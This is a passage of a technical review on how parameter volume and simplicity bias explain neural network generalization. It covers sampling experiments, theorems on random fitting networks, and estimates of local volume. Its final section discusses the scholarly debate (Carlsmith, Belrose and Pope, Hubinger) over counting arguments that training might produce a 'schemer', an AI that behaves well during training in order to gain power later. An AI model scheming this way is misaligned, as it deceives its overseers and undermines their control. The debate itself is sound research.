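With 600 MNIST images, a typical network that fits the training data scores 65 points above chance (10%) without any optimizer, and full-batch training adds 13.5 points. With 30 images, a typical fitting network scores 18.5 points above chance, and training adds 30.2. This is good evidence for the architectural claim, since the prior accounts for most of the accuracy once there are a few hundred examples.

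Full-batch training was more accurate than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, network and training set size. Training's advantage over sampling must therefore come from some part of the procedure other than the noise of random batches, such as the starting point or the use of gradients.

### Why the density sharpens

For all three networks and both datasets, the peak in the density became sharper as the training set grew, meaning that fitting networks with a test accuracy a few points from the most common value became rarer relative to those at that value.

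A network with test accuracy Q fits D random examples with probability roughly Q^D. If g₀(Q) networks have that accuracy before training data are considered, about g(Q) = g₀(Q) × Q^D of them fit all D examples. A network that is 80% accurate is about 55 times as likely to fit 30 examples as one that is 70% accurate, and more than 10^34 times as likely to fit 600. More data therefore moves the peak of g towards higher accuracy. The factor Q^D also sharpens the peak by adding D/Q² to the curvature of ln g there. For the base network, D/Q² is about 370 with 30 MNIST images and about 1,070 with 600. The rest of the curvature depends on g₀, so Q^D explains only part of the sharpening.

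*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) reports a related effect in the regions of low training loss around individual trained networks. Networks trained on all of MNIST also fit a small subset of it, and they generalize far better than networks trained on the subset alone, but the regions around them have much less volume. Good solutions therefore exist even when data are scarce, but a random search is unlikely to find them. Adding data shrinks the regions around poor solutions faster than those around good ones.

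Pakman and colleagues conclude that when data are scarce, SGD reaches unusual networks that generalize much better than typical ones, and that typical networks catch up as the data increase. The rise in sampled accuracy supports this, but the narrower peak alone does not. If training still ends 13.5 points above a narrower peak, the trained networks may be as unusual as before, or more so.

We cannot tell from the experiment how unusual the trained networks are, because each density curve covers only ten percentage points of test accuracy. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the walks covered test accuracies from 62.0% to 71.9%, while full-batch training reached 83.2%.

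### How far training set size explains the conflict

Averaged over the three networks and two datasets, the advantage of full-batch training was 26.8 points with 30 images, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. Most of the decline came between 30 and 300 images. Of the twelve comparisons, six with full batches and six with small ones, four had a larger gap at 600 images than at 300. For example, the advantage of full-batch training for the deeper network on MNIST rose from 8.3 points to 12.6. Trained accuracy varied by several points in many of these settings, so the increases may be noise, but the data do not establish a steady decline either.

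No gap fell below 5 points, and with 600 training images from MNIST, the sampled base network still made more than twice as many errors as the full-batch one. The full MNIST training set is 100 times larger, and the gap may close at that size or settle at a few points. Some narrowing is inevitable as both methods approach 100% accuracy.

The explanation also fits Yang and colleagues' results less well than Pakman and colleagues suggest. Pakman and colleagues describe those experiments as using large samples, but the MNIST experiment had only 250 training images and the first spiral task had 40 points. Yang and colleagues found that sampled networks did better than SGD with 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues found that they did 6 to 17 points worse with 300, depending on the network and batch size. The 50 extra images can hardly explain these opposite results.

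Yang and colleagues' network had 1.4 parameters per training image, while the base network of Pakman and colleagues had about 250. Yang and colleagues found that sampling loses its advantage as networks widen, so the number of parameters may matter as much as the amount of data. The restriction to low training loss probably helped the sampled networks too. Neither group has run an experiment that changes one of these factors at a time, which could separate their effects.

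Binary weights make the count possible but add further uncertainty, because hardly anyone trains image classifiers this way. BinaryConnect also may not find the best binary networks, and a better training method would widen the gap. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate geometric effects rather than model large-scale training, and they leave networks with continuous weights to future work.

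The studies also disagree about the effects of width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that width made little difference to the accuracy of guess and check and that depth reduced it. Zhang found that sampled networks improved with depth and got worse with width, which he called counterintuitive. In the binary networks, doubling the hidden units raised the accuracy of sampled networks by about one or two points in five of six cases. The extra layer raised accuracy with 30 images and lowered it with 600. These effects seem to depend on the particular networks and data, as Pakman and colleagues also conclude.

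### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

Some accounts treat large volume and simplicity bias as separate explanations of generalization. Pakman and colleagues argue that volume cannot be the more basic of the two, because whether a network generalizes well depends on labels outside the training set. Suppose we keep the training labels of a two-class problem but reverse every test label. The same networks still fit the training data and occupy the same volumes, but those that were 90% accurate on the test set are now 10% accurate. The volume hypothesis would be true for the first problem and false for the second, although the networks and training data are the same.

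Simplicity bias avoids this problem because it describes how random parameters distribute probability over functions before anyone chooses a task. Good solutions then have large volume because the prior matches the target. Pakman and colleagues say that without that match, the volume hypothesis is either ill-defined or a tautology.

The logic is sound, but their experiment does not test it. They interpret the sharpening as probability concentrating on a smaller set of functions, in line with simplicity bias, but they measured only the sampled networks' accuracy, not the complexity of the functions those networks compute. By the rough calculation above, accuracy should rise with more data under any prior that gives accurate networks enough volume, whether or not those networks are simple.

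## What is proved about fitting networks drawn at random

Theorems can cover training sets too large for experiments with random sampling, but they have to assume something about the target function, because no method predicts well for every possible labeling. The positive results assume that some small network computes the target, and they apply to guess and check on a much larger network.

The counting argument for guess and check shows that the error after n training examples is at most about ln(1/p)/n, where p is the prior probability of the target. The argument lacked a proof that, for a large network, p is large enough to make this bound useful.

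### Small networks inside large ones

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, supplied this proof by counting parameter settings. They illustrate it with a version of the earlier argument about random programs. Suppose a computer runs a file up to the word END and ignores the rest. In a 100-bit file, a 20-bit program, including END, leaves 80 bits free, while a 90-bit program leaves only ten, so many more files run the shorter program. If the format allowed exactly one file per program, a random file would be equally likely to run any program, short or long.

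A network's surplus units correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose the small network has 10 units in each layer and the large one has 1,000. The large network computes the same function as the small one if 10 units in each large layer copy the small network's weights and every weight from the other 990 units to the copied units is zero. The weights leading into the surplus units can then take any values, because those units don't affect the output. If each weight has Q possible values, a single surplus unit with 1,000 incoming weights has at least Q^1000 settings that leave the function unchanged.

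Buzaglo and colleagues draw each parameter uniformly from Q values, one of which is zero. The prior probability of the target is then at least Q^−c, where c is the number of parameters that must take a particular value:

c = sum over layers of w_l × (W_(l−1) + 1)

Here w_l is the number of units in layer l of the small network, W_(l−1) is the number of units in layer l−1 of the large network, and the 1 stands for the bias. The large network has about W_l × W_(l−1) weights per layer, but that product does not appear in c.

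The count falls further if each unit also has an adjustable scale that multiplies its weighted sum, much as in batch normalization. Setting a surplus unit's scale and bias to zero switches the unit off, so its outgoing weights become free too. In this case c is the sum of w_l × w_(l−1) + 2W_l.

The table applies these formulas to networks with 10 inputs, two hidden layers and one output. The hidden layers have 10 units each in the small network and 1,000 each in the large one, and every parameter can take four values.

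| What the bound counts | Parameters counted | Examples that guarantee an error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The small network on its own | 231 | 3,200 |
| Large network with scales, random fitting parameters | 4,212 | 58,500 |
| Large network without scales, random fitting parameters | 11,121 | 154,000 |
| Every parameter of the large network without scales | 1,013,001 | 14 million |

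The large network needs many more examples than the small one, but far fewer than its million parameters would suggest.

A related result addresses the volume hypothesis directly. For the network with scales and almost every training set of 60,000 examples, fewer than one in 100 billion of the parameter settings that fit the data have an error above 10%. This does not guarantee that SGD generalizes, since a training procedure could still favor the rare bad settings. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical algorithms favor them.

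The target can have a tiny prior probability because the amount of data needed depends on that probability only through its logarithm. For example, a ReLU network with 20 hidden units can compute the parity of 20 binary inputs using small whole-number parameters. In a network with 1,000 hidden units and 64 possible values per parameter, c is 1,421, and the prior probability of parity is guaranteed only to be at least about 10^−2567. About 59,200 of the million or so possible inputs are still enough for an error of at most 10%. The guarantee covers the amount of data but not the computing time, and guess and check might need something like 10^2567 guesses.

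Nobody knows how small a network could be and still compute the target for image classification, so Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the error of real networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet-50, with an error of 25% and two-bit weights, the small network could have only 5% as many channels per layer, or about 159,000 parameters in total. For ResNet-18, with an error of 30%, it could have only 12.5% as many channels per layer, or 241,000 parameters.

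These small networks could still compute complicated functions, but the theorem also requires them to make no errors. This is a demanding assumption, since even the full ResNet-50 mislabels a quarter of the test images. Buzaglo and colleagues extend the result to small networks that make some errors, but the number of examples needed then grows with the square of 1/error instead of in proportion to 1/error.

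### Wrong labels in the training data

If some training labels are wrong, a network that fits them all must differ from the target. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for networks with binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1, and units that output 0 or 1. A small network generates the labels, and each label then flips with probability r.

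The proof builds a fitting network from two parallel parts, one that copies the small network and one that memorizes which training labels were flipped. The last layers combine the two, reversing the first part's output wherever the second indicates a flip.

If a fraction r of the n training labels is flipped, recording which ones takes about nH(r) bits, where H is the entropy formula from the section on random networks. The hard step was to build a memorizing network that needs barely more than one binary weight per bit. Extra units again multiply the number of equivalent weight settings, so a large random network fits the noisy training set with probability at least roughly 2^(−nH(r)). The earlier PAC-Bayes bound then limits the error on equally noisy test labels to about 1 − 2^(−H(r)), which is 28% for a flip rate of 10%.

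Harel and colleagues prove that if the label flips are independent of the inputs, the error approaches 2r(1 − r), where r is the flip rate, or 18% when r is 10%. A network that gave the wrong answer on 10% of new inputs would have the same error, because it disagrees with the test label when exactly one of them is wrong. Random fitting networks are therefore wrong on new inputs about as often as the training labels were wrong. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, as opposed to benign overfitting, where fitting the noise does no harm, and catastrophic overfitting, where predictions become useless. The smallest network that fits the data has the same limiting error, so drawing a fitting network at random does as well as choosing the smallest one.

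The conditions are far from practice. For n training examples, the network must have at least 16 layers, each wider than about n^(3/4), and the bound includes an error term that grows with the number of units divided by n. For 50,000 examples, n^(3/4) is about 3,300. Sixteen layers of that width have more than 50,000 units, so the error term exceeds 1 unless its unspecified constant is small. Also, n must be well above the square of the number of inputs. For MNIST, that square is about ten times the size of the training set.

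### Why continuous weights needed a new proof

Counting exact copies works only if each weight has a limited number of possible values. With continuous weights, a random network has zero probability of containing an exact copy of a smaller one, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of landing on a given line. Buzaglo and colleagues could handle continuous weights only in networks with one hidden layer, and only if the training data was a certain distance from the units' thresholds.

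Madhow and Wang proved a result for continuous ReLU networks of any depth, with every parameter drawn uniformly between −M and M. They replace exact copies with approximate ones, so that every parameter has some room to vary:

1. Each parameter copied from the small network may lie anywhere in a narrow interval around its original value.
2. Each surplus unit has a bias close to −M, and the weights leading to it from the copied units are close to zero. Its weighted sum is then negative, and ReLU turns it into exactly zero.
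3. The weights leading out of the surplus units may take any value between −M and M, since they only ever multiply zero.

The volume of this set is the product of the lengths of all the intervals. Let the small network have width w and depth d, and the large network width W and depth D. In each of the D layers, most of the narrow intervals belong to the weights from the w copied units to the W units of the next layer. There are about wWD such weights across all layers, out of about W²D in total.

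The intervals have to be narrow because a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. In the worst case it grows by a constant factor per layer, so the allowed intervals shrink exponentially with d. This adds a factor of d to the logarithm of the volume. The extra D − d layers can simply pass the values on, so they do not make the growth exponential in D. With n training examples, the error is then at most of the order of

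wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the number of inputs and outputs. "Error" here means the probability that the output for a new input differs from the target by more than a tolerance τ, and the network must match the training data to within the same tolerance.

Nobody has to know w or d in advance, because the bound holds for every small network that matches the target closely enough. The guarantee is the lowest of these bounds. Some deep networks are much more stable than the worst case, and for them the factor d can shrink to a logarithmic factor.

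The formula describes how the error scales, but it doesn't give a usable guarantee for ordinary networks. Suppose w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, with ten inputs, all inputs and parameters between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01. Including the logarithmic factors, an error of at most 10% requires about 72 million examples times an unspecified constant, while the large network has about nine million parameters.

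Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the training labels by a bounded amount. The small network then needs an extra part that memorizes about m/D of the changes in each layer, and the bound rises to the order of W(wD + m)d/n. If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of the order of W times that fraction. For a width W of 1,000, the bound is useful only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. Harel and colleagues' limit does not multiply the fraction of wrong labels by the width, but their proof covers only binary networks.

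### Recovering a matrix from a few measurements

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. The task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is (1, 2) and the second starts with 3, its other entry must be 6.

In general, a measurement multiplies each entry of the unknown matrix by a known number and adds the results. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries, so 15 measurements leave ten independent directions unmeasured, and infinitely many matrices fit the data. A rank-one matrix of this size has only nine degrees of freedom, so 15 measurements are normally enough to identify it if the learner is biased toward low rank. Alexander and colleagues measure generalization by the error in the unmeasured directions.

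The learner represents its matrix X as a product of d matrices:

X = X_d × … × X_2 × X_1

This is called matrix factorization, a common simplified model of a neural network. The number of factors d is the depth, and the inner dimension k is the width. The basic version has linear units, but one can apply an activation function between the factors. The width is always large enough for X to have any rank, so the architecture does not force a low-rank answer.

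### Why width makes guess and check fail

With two factors and linear units, each entry of X is a sum over the k inner units:

X_ij = a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + … + a_ik b_kj

If the a's and b's are random and k is large, each entry is approximately Gaussian, like the output of a wide random network. Two entries in the same row share the same a's but have different b's, which are independent and average zero, so the entries are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated variables with a joint Gaussian distribution are independent, so the entries are approximately independent when k is large.

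A very wide random product is thus a table of independent noise, so conditioning on the measured directions gives no information about the others. In the 2 × 2 example, knowing the entries 1, 2 and 3 would leave the fourth as uncertain as before. Alexander and colleagues prove this for any fixed depth and activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh. With Gaussian weights, the probability that guess and check generalizes well differs by at most the order of 1/√k from the probability for a random draw that ignores the data.

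For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, which covers two factors with linear units. Starting from very small random weights and taking small steps, gradient descent reaches a low error in the unmeasured directions, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. The measurements must satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning they roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, so two clearly different low-rank matrices cannot give nearly the same measurements. As far as Alexander and colleagues know, this comparison is the first proof that gradient descent can generalize better than guess and check.

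The two theorems use different weight distributions, however. The guess-and-check theorem keeps the variance fixed as the width grows, apart from the usual scaling by width, while the gradient descent theorem requires the variance to shrink at least as fast as k^−13.5. A tiny variance might help guess and check too, because among the matrices that fit the data, it would favour those that need only small weights. With two linear factors, these are the matrices with the smallest sum of singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches space along its main directions), and they tend to have low rank. The guess-and-check theorem therefore shows that the method fails under a standard prior, but not that it fails under every prior.

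### Why depth helps

Multiplying many random matrices, by contrast, tends to give a product close to rank one. Each factor stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If the ratio between the two largest singular values grows by a factor of 1.5 per multiplication, it grows about 3,300-fold over 20 multiplications, and all the other singular values become negligible compared with the largest.

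Alexander and colleagues use this to show that guess and check succeeds in deep factorizations. They assume linear units, a target of rank one and size one, and measurements with the restricted isometry property, and they rescale the random weights so that the product always has size one. A draw that fits the measurements is then usually close to rank one, so its difference from the target is close to a matrix of rank at most two. The restricted isometry property ensures that such a matrix is small if its measurements are small, so the draw is close to the target. The probability that a fitting draw generalizes badly falls at least as fast as 1/d.

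Their experiments used 5 × 5 matrices, 15 measurements and a rank-one target, and report the median of eight trials for each setting.

| | Guess and check | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Wider, with two factors | Gets worse until it is no better than a random draw that ignores the data | Low error at all widths with linear units and tanh, higher with leaky ReLU |
| Deeper, with a width of five | Improves and approaches gradient descent | Low error throughout |

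The theorems do not cover Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that guess and check took too long. The experiments stopped at a depth of ten because gradients in deeper products were so small that gradient descent was very slow.

Alexander and colleagues list several limitations. The bounds contain unspecified constants, so they are informative only when the width or depth is large enough. The theorem on width assumes a fixed threshold for how closely guess and check must fit the measurements, so it does not rule out that a much closer fit would restore generalization. They also prove a version without this restriction, but under much stronger assumptions. Only the theorem on depth rescales the prior, so the two theorems describe different learners.

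### How far the positive and negative results agree

The theorems do not contradict one another. In the positive results, the number of examples needed grows with the width of the large network. In the table above, doubling the hidden layers to 2,000 units raises the count for the network without scales from 11,121 to 22,121, so 154,000 examples no longer guarantee an error below 10%. If the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, which is the limit Alexander and colleagues study, these bounds guarantee nothing. The positive theorems do not show that width is harmful, though, because an upper bound can grow even if the error does not.

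The positive results also use test examples from the same distribution as the training examples, while matrix factorization uses test directions perpendicular to everything the learner has measured, which is harder. The learner can't compensate by taking many independent measurements, because 25 of them determine a 5 × 5 matrix and leave nothing to predict.

The failure of wide factorizations also doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the infinitely wide NNGP was accurate on MNIST. Alexander and colleagues' proof suggests why. They show that each column of X is the output of an ordinary network whose input has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. No two of these inputs share a nonzero entry, so with linear units or tanh, the outputs for different columns become independent in a wide network. Two pictures of the same digit share many pixels,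 so their outputs remain correlated at any width, and fitting one picture still provides information about the other. This is consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that width made little difference to guess and check on images.

The theorem on depth also depends on the match between prior and target. Very deep linear products are nearly always close to rank one, which suits a rank-one target. If the target had rank two, almost no random draw would come close to it, and guess and check would lose its advantage. On images, Peleg and Hein found that extra layers made guess and check less accurate, so the benefit of depth in this simplified model does not extend to deep networks in general.

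## Parameter volume around trained networks and its use in arguments about AI goals

Guessing parameters at random will never produce a large network that fits its training data, and the theorems on random networks that do fit give only lower bounds on the volume of a good function. Another approach is to estimate the parameter volume around a network that is already trained.

### Estimating local volume

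Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call this quantity the local volume. They start by deciding which parameter settings count as close to the trained network, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' outputs:

KL = average over inputs of Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the trained network and the other network give to answer y. A parameter setting belongs to the neighbourhood if the KL divergence stays below a limit, usually 0.01, along the whole straight line from the trained network to that setting. On a question with two answers, changing a probability from 50% to 57% gives a divergence of about 0.01.

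The ordinary volume of such a neighbourhood can be infinite. In a dataset of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each setting of the parameters by its probability under the distribution used to initialize the network. Local volume is then the chance that a random initialization lands in the neighbourhood.

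The basic method, which builds on earlier work by Huang and colleagues, has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction in parameter space.
2. Search along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r^n, where n is the number of parameters. The ordinary volume is a known constant times this average. For the weighted version, r^n is replaced by an integral of the initialization density along the line.

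The exponent n makes the average hard to estimate by sampling. In their smallest network, with 4,810 parameters, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 6 × 10^20 times as much. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the longest direction in the sample, and the directions that contribute most to the true average are too rare to be sampled.

Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and because of the short axes it typically reaches the boundary at a distance of about 1.4. With 1,000 parameters, a typical volume estimate from a random direction would be about 850 orders of magnitude too small.

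Importance sampling reduces this error by sampling long directions more often and then dividing each result by a factor that corrects for the oversampling. In the example, ideal sampling would in effect turn the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 10, and every direction would give the right answer. For a real network, the ideal correction would require the curvature of the divergence in every direction, a matrix with n² entries. Scherlis and Belrose instead used one number per parameter. For the larger networks, they took these numbers from Adam, which already keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient.

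Scherlis and Belrose could compare corrections without knowing the true volume, because the chance of overestimating it by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. A correction that gives a much larger volume is therefore almost certainly more accurate. They were surprised that, in the smallest network, the corrections with one number per parameter clearly beat the full matrix.

### Results for three networks

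The other two networks were a convolutional network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. For Pythia, the estimated chance of landing in the neighbourhood was about one in 10^360,000,000.

That comes to about 39 bits of information per parameter, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the true probability is much higher, or the initialization distribution is an inefficient way to describe trained weights. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, and they suggest checking them against a slower method based on Langevin dynamics.

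Local volume also differs from the prior P(f), which counts every setting that computes the function, anywhere in parameter space. Reordering 1,000 hidden units alone gives about 10^2568 equivalent networks, each with its own neighbourhood. That number is negligible compared with 10^360,000,000, but nobody knows how much volume lies in regions that no such symmetry connects to the trained network.

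Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" version of the CIFAR-10 network to compare good and bad generalization. An extra term in its loss rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized worse. At the end of training, its local volume was smaller than the normal network's, with or without the correction. It had been larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation and poison sets diverged strongly.

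This is what the volume hypothesis predicts, since ordinary training should rarely end in a region with so little volume. But both estimates are lower bounds, and the difference between them may not equal the difference between the true volumes. The result also depends on one kind of poisoning. It shows that a network trained to fail has less volume around it, but it does not show whether volume explains the smaller differences between ordinary trained networks.

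### Strong and weak versions of the volume hypothesis

The strong form of the volume hypothesis is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Even Langevin dynamics would take too long to reach the posterior, and ordinary gradient descent gives the wrong distribution even within a single valley, because it moves faster along steep directions. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and the initial variance is 1 in both. After one unit of training time, gradient descent reduces the variances to e^−2 and e^−20, so the first is about 66 million times the second, whereas Langevin dynamics would settle at a ratio of 10.

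A weaker version concerns only the choice between valleys. It holds that the probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of the neighbourhood that contains it, however training distributes the parameters inside. Scherlis and Belrose also endorse a still more modest version. Let A and B be two regions with similarly low training loss, for example one that generalizes well and one that does not. Then

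ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln[V(A)/V(B)] + ln[d(A)/d(B)]

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, V is the region's prior volume, and d is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density there. The equation is true by definition. The hypothesis is that, for suitable choices of A and B, the volume term is larger than the density term.

This is compatible with a very large optimizer bias. If A has 10^100 times the volume of B, and training favours B by a factor of 10^60 per unit of volume, training still ends in A 10^40 times as often. But if A has only 100 times the volume, a factor of 1,000 in favour of B is enough to make B the more common result.

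Whether the density term outweighs the volume term therefore depends on which regions are compared. In Peleg and Hein's experiment with 16 images, properly initialized SGD was clearly more accurate than guess and check, so the density term apparently outweighs the volume term when A contains the moderately accurate fitting networks and B the very accurate ones. The volume term may well be larger when ordinary networks are compared with poisoned ones. The volume hypothesis could then explain why training avoids terrible solutions without explaining how accurate networks become.

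A direct test would measure the volume of initial parameter settings from which training leads to a given behaviour, which is essentially P_SGD(f|S). Scherlis and Belrose propose this as future work.

### Volume and flatness

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it. Researchers have long associated flat minima with good generalization, and flat minima tend to have more volume around them. But flatness is a property of a parameter setting, and both flat and sharp settings can produce the same function.

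Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make a minimum of its loss look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions. For example, a network with one hidden ReLU unit might multiply its input by w1 and the unit's output by w2. For an input of 1 and a correct output of 1, the squared loss is (w1w2 − 1)²/2. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and compute the same function, but the steepest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second.

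The prior P(f) avoids this problem because it adds up all the parameter settings that compute f. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) proposed log P(f) as a predictor of how well a network generalizes once it has reached zero training error. On image classification, it was a significantly more robust predictor than flatness. Rescaling the parameters made the local flatness measures fail but left P(f) unchanged. With several variants of SGD, log P(f) also still correlated well with generalization as the complexity of the data varied.

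Harder or noisier data should lower P(f) and raise test error, so this correlation does not show how much the optimizer contributes on a fixed dataset. It does suggest that flatness predicts generalization partly because it is a rough local proxy for the function's total parameter volume.

Local volume falls between the two. In the example with two weights, rescaling stretches the neighbourhood in one direction and shrinks it by the same factor in the other, so its ordinary volume stays the same. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, the stretching and shrinking no longer cancel, and the volume changes. Weighting by the initialization distribution also lowers the volume of a setting with unusually large weights.

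### Smaller volumes with more data

A large volume does not guarantee good generalization either. Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on all of MNIST generalized better than networks trained on a small part of it, but had less volume around them. They measured the region where the loss on the small training set stayed below 0.1, using 500 random directions per network without the importance-sampling correction. On 60 MNIST images, most ways of averaging or comparing the distances to the edge of the region gave the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend only on a few long directions.

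They also measured each network on its training data. For image tasks, the longest radius fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples. The last column below is calculated from their fitted exponents.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, all training images | Test accuracy, 0.1% of training images | Longest radius after a 1,000-fold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.7% | 67.5% | 28% of its former length |
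| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.1% | 70.5% | 55% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 19.7% | 10% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.5% | 23.0% | 20% |

Volume depends on the radius raised to the power of the number of parameters, so when the radius shrinks to 55%, the volume shrinks by a far larger factor.

Mislabeled examples shrank the volume more than the same number of correctly labeled ones. Adding about 3% mislabeled images was usually enough to shrink it noticeably. Most small-volume solutions are probably bad and a few are very good, so an optimizer that just looked for sharp minima would be unlikely to find the good ones.

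These findings seem to conflict with Scherlis and Belrose's prediction that, among networks with low training loss, those with larger neighbourhoods generalize better. The two groups' different definitions of a neighbourhood may explain this, but a simpler explanation is that volume falls as a network stores more information, whether useful or harmful. Pythia's local volume, for example, fell throughout training as the model learned. Comparing volumes is therefore most informative for networks that have learned from the same correct data.

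In one of Fan and colleagues' tests on a fixed dataset, larger volume went with better accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimization, which minimizes the loss at the worst nearby point in parameter space, produced larger volumes and slightly more accurate networks than AdamW. Grokking showed the opposite relationship. As training on modular arithmetic continued from 500 to 5,000 epochs, test accuracy rose sharply and training loss hardly changed, but the volume shrank steadily.

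Training also did not always find the largest region. On large datasets for modular arithmetic and for separating points on a spiral surface, it sometimes found smaller regions than those around networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that these small regions may be numerous enough to have a large total volume. This is possible, but they did not count the regions, and without a count the volume hypothesis is hard to refute.

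### Counting arguments about hidden goals

How to count networks also matters in a dispute about AI safety. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith asks whether an AI system might be a "schemer", one that behaves well during training only to gain power later. One reason to expect schemers is a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

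The strict counting argument in Carlsmith's report is based on how many different goals would lead a system to earn high reward in training. A system that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training is useful for reaching nearly any such goal. More kinds of schemer are therefore possible, so SGD should select a schemer, other things being equal.

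Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, which does not assign equal probability to each goal. He argues that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He grants that this is "not especially principled". His estimates assume that the system already pursues goals and has trained on long, varied tasks.

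Nora Belrose, who later co-wrote the paper on local volume, and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with a parallel argument about overfitting. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit, so by this reasoning SGD should produce networks that overfit.

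Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. With 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from questions to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these agree with all 992 training examples. The proportion of those that get more than half of the other questions right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet trained networks generalize to new additions.

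Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides the possibilities. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that they had offered no alternative for cases where evidence is scarce. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and nothing else is known, most people would spread their suspicion widely, even though no random process chose the murderer. He thinks the same caution supports giving scheming some weight.

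### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger's earlier talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treated the question as one about inductive bias. He described a network trained on data in which colour and shape both predict the label. When the colours are swapped, the network consistently classifies by colour, although shape fitted the training data equally well. To predict whether a system becomes deceptive, we likewise have to ask which of the solutions that fit the training data is simpler and easier for gradient descent to find.

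In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions gives the wrong answer, but said that his argument counts the ways to implement them. If the training data are points on a line, a program that draws the line is shorter than one that memorizes the points. The shorter program leaves more bits free to vary, as in Buzaglo and colleagues' example of a 100-bit file, so more of the possible files contain it. This count correctly favours the line, even when the memorizing programs include every possible answer for new points.

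Hubinger therefore rejected the comparison with overfitting. In his view, a sound counting argument predicts that networks generalize, and it could still predict scheming if there are many ways to implement schemers. He admitted that he had no conclusive proof that deception is likely in neural networks, and that researchers do not understand the parameter space well enough to do the count.

Belrose objected that giving short programs more weight is itself a substantial assumption about what is likely, and that nothing guarantees it holds for neural networks. She accepted weighting parameter settings by the actual initialization distribution but would not call that a counting argument, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

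Both sides can use the results of Mingard and colleagues. In their later paper, Scherlis and Belrose cite these results as evidence that SGD may approximately sample the posterior. If it does, functions have very unequal probabilities, and the overfitting argument fails for the reason Belrose and Pope give. Parameter volume would also be the right thing to measure, as Hubinger's version requires. The results give the strict argument little support, because equally numerous kinds of goals may occupy different volumes. Mingard and colleagues did not measure the volume of networks with any kind of goal.

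### Whether schemers would have large volume

Schemers may occupy a large volume of parameter space because a schemer's goal can be very simple, since almost any goal can motivate scheming. The intended goal has to be specific and probably takes longer to describe. Planning and deception may add little complexity if a capable system needs most of the same machinery anyway.

Belrose and Pope reply that an overfitting network could also follow a very simple rule outside the training set, such as giving a constant answer, yet networks do not usually do this. They add that a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, whereas networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. There is good evidence for this bias in random ReLU networks, but it is less clear how it applies to a trained language model, where a small change in the text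 can cause a large change in the learned features.

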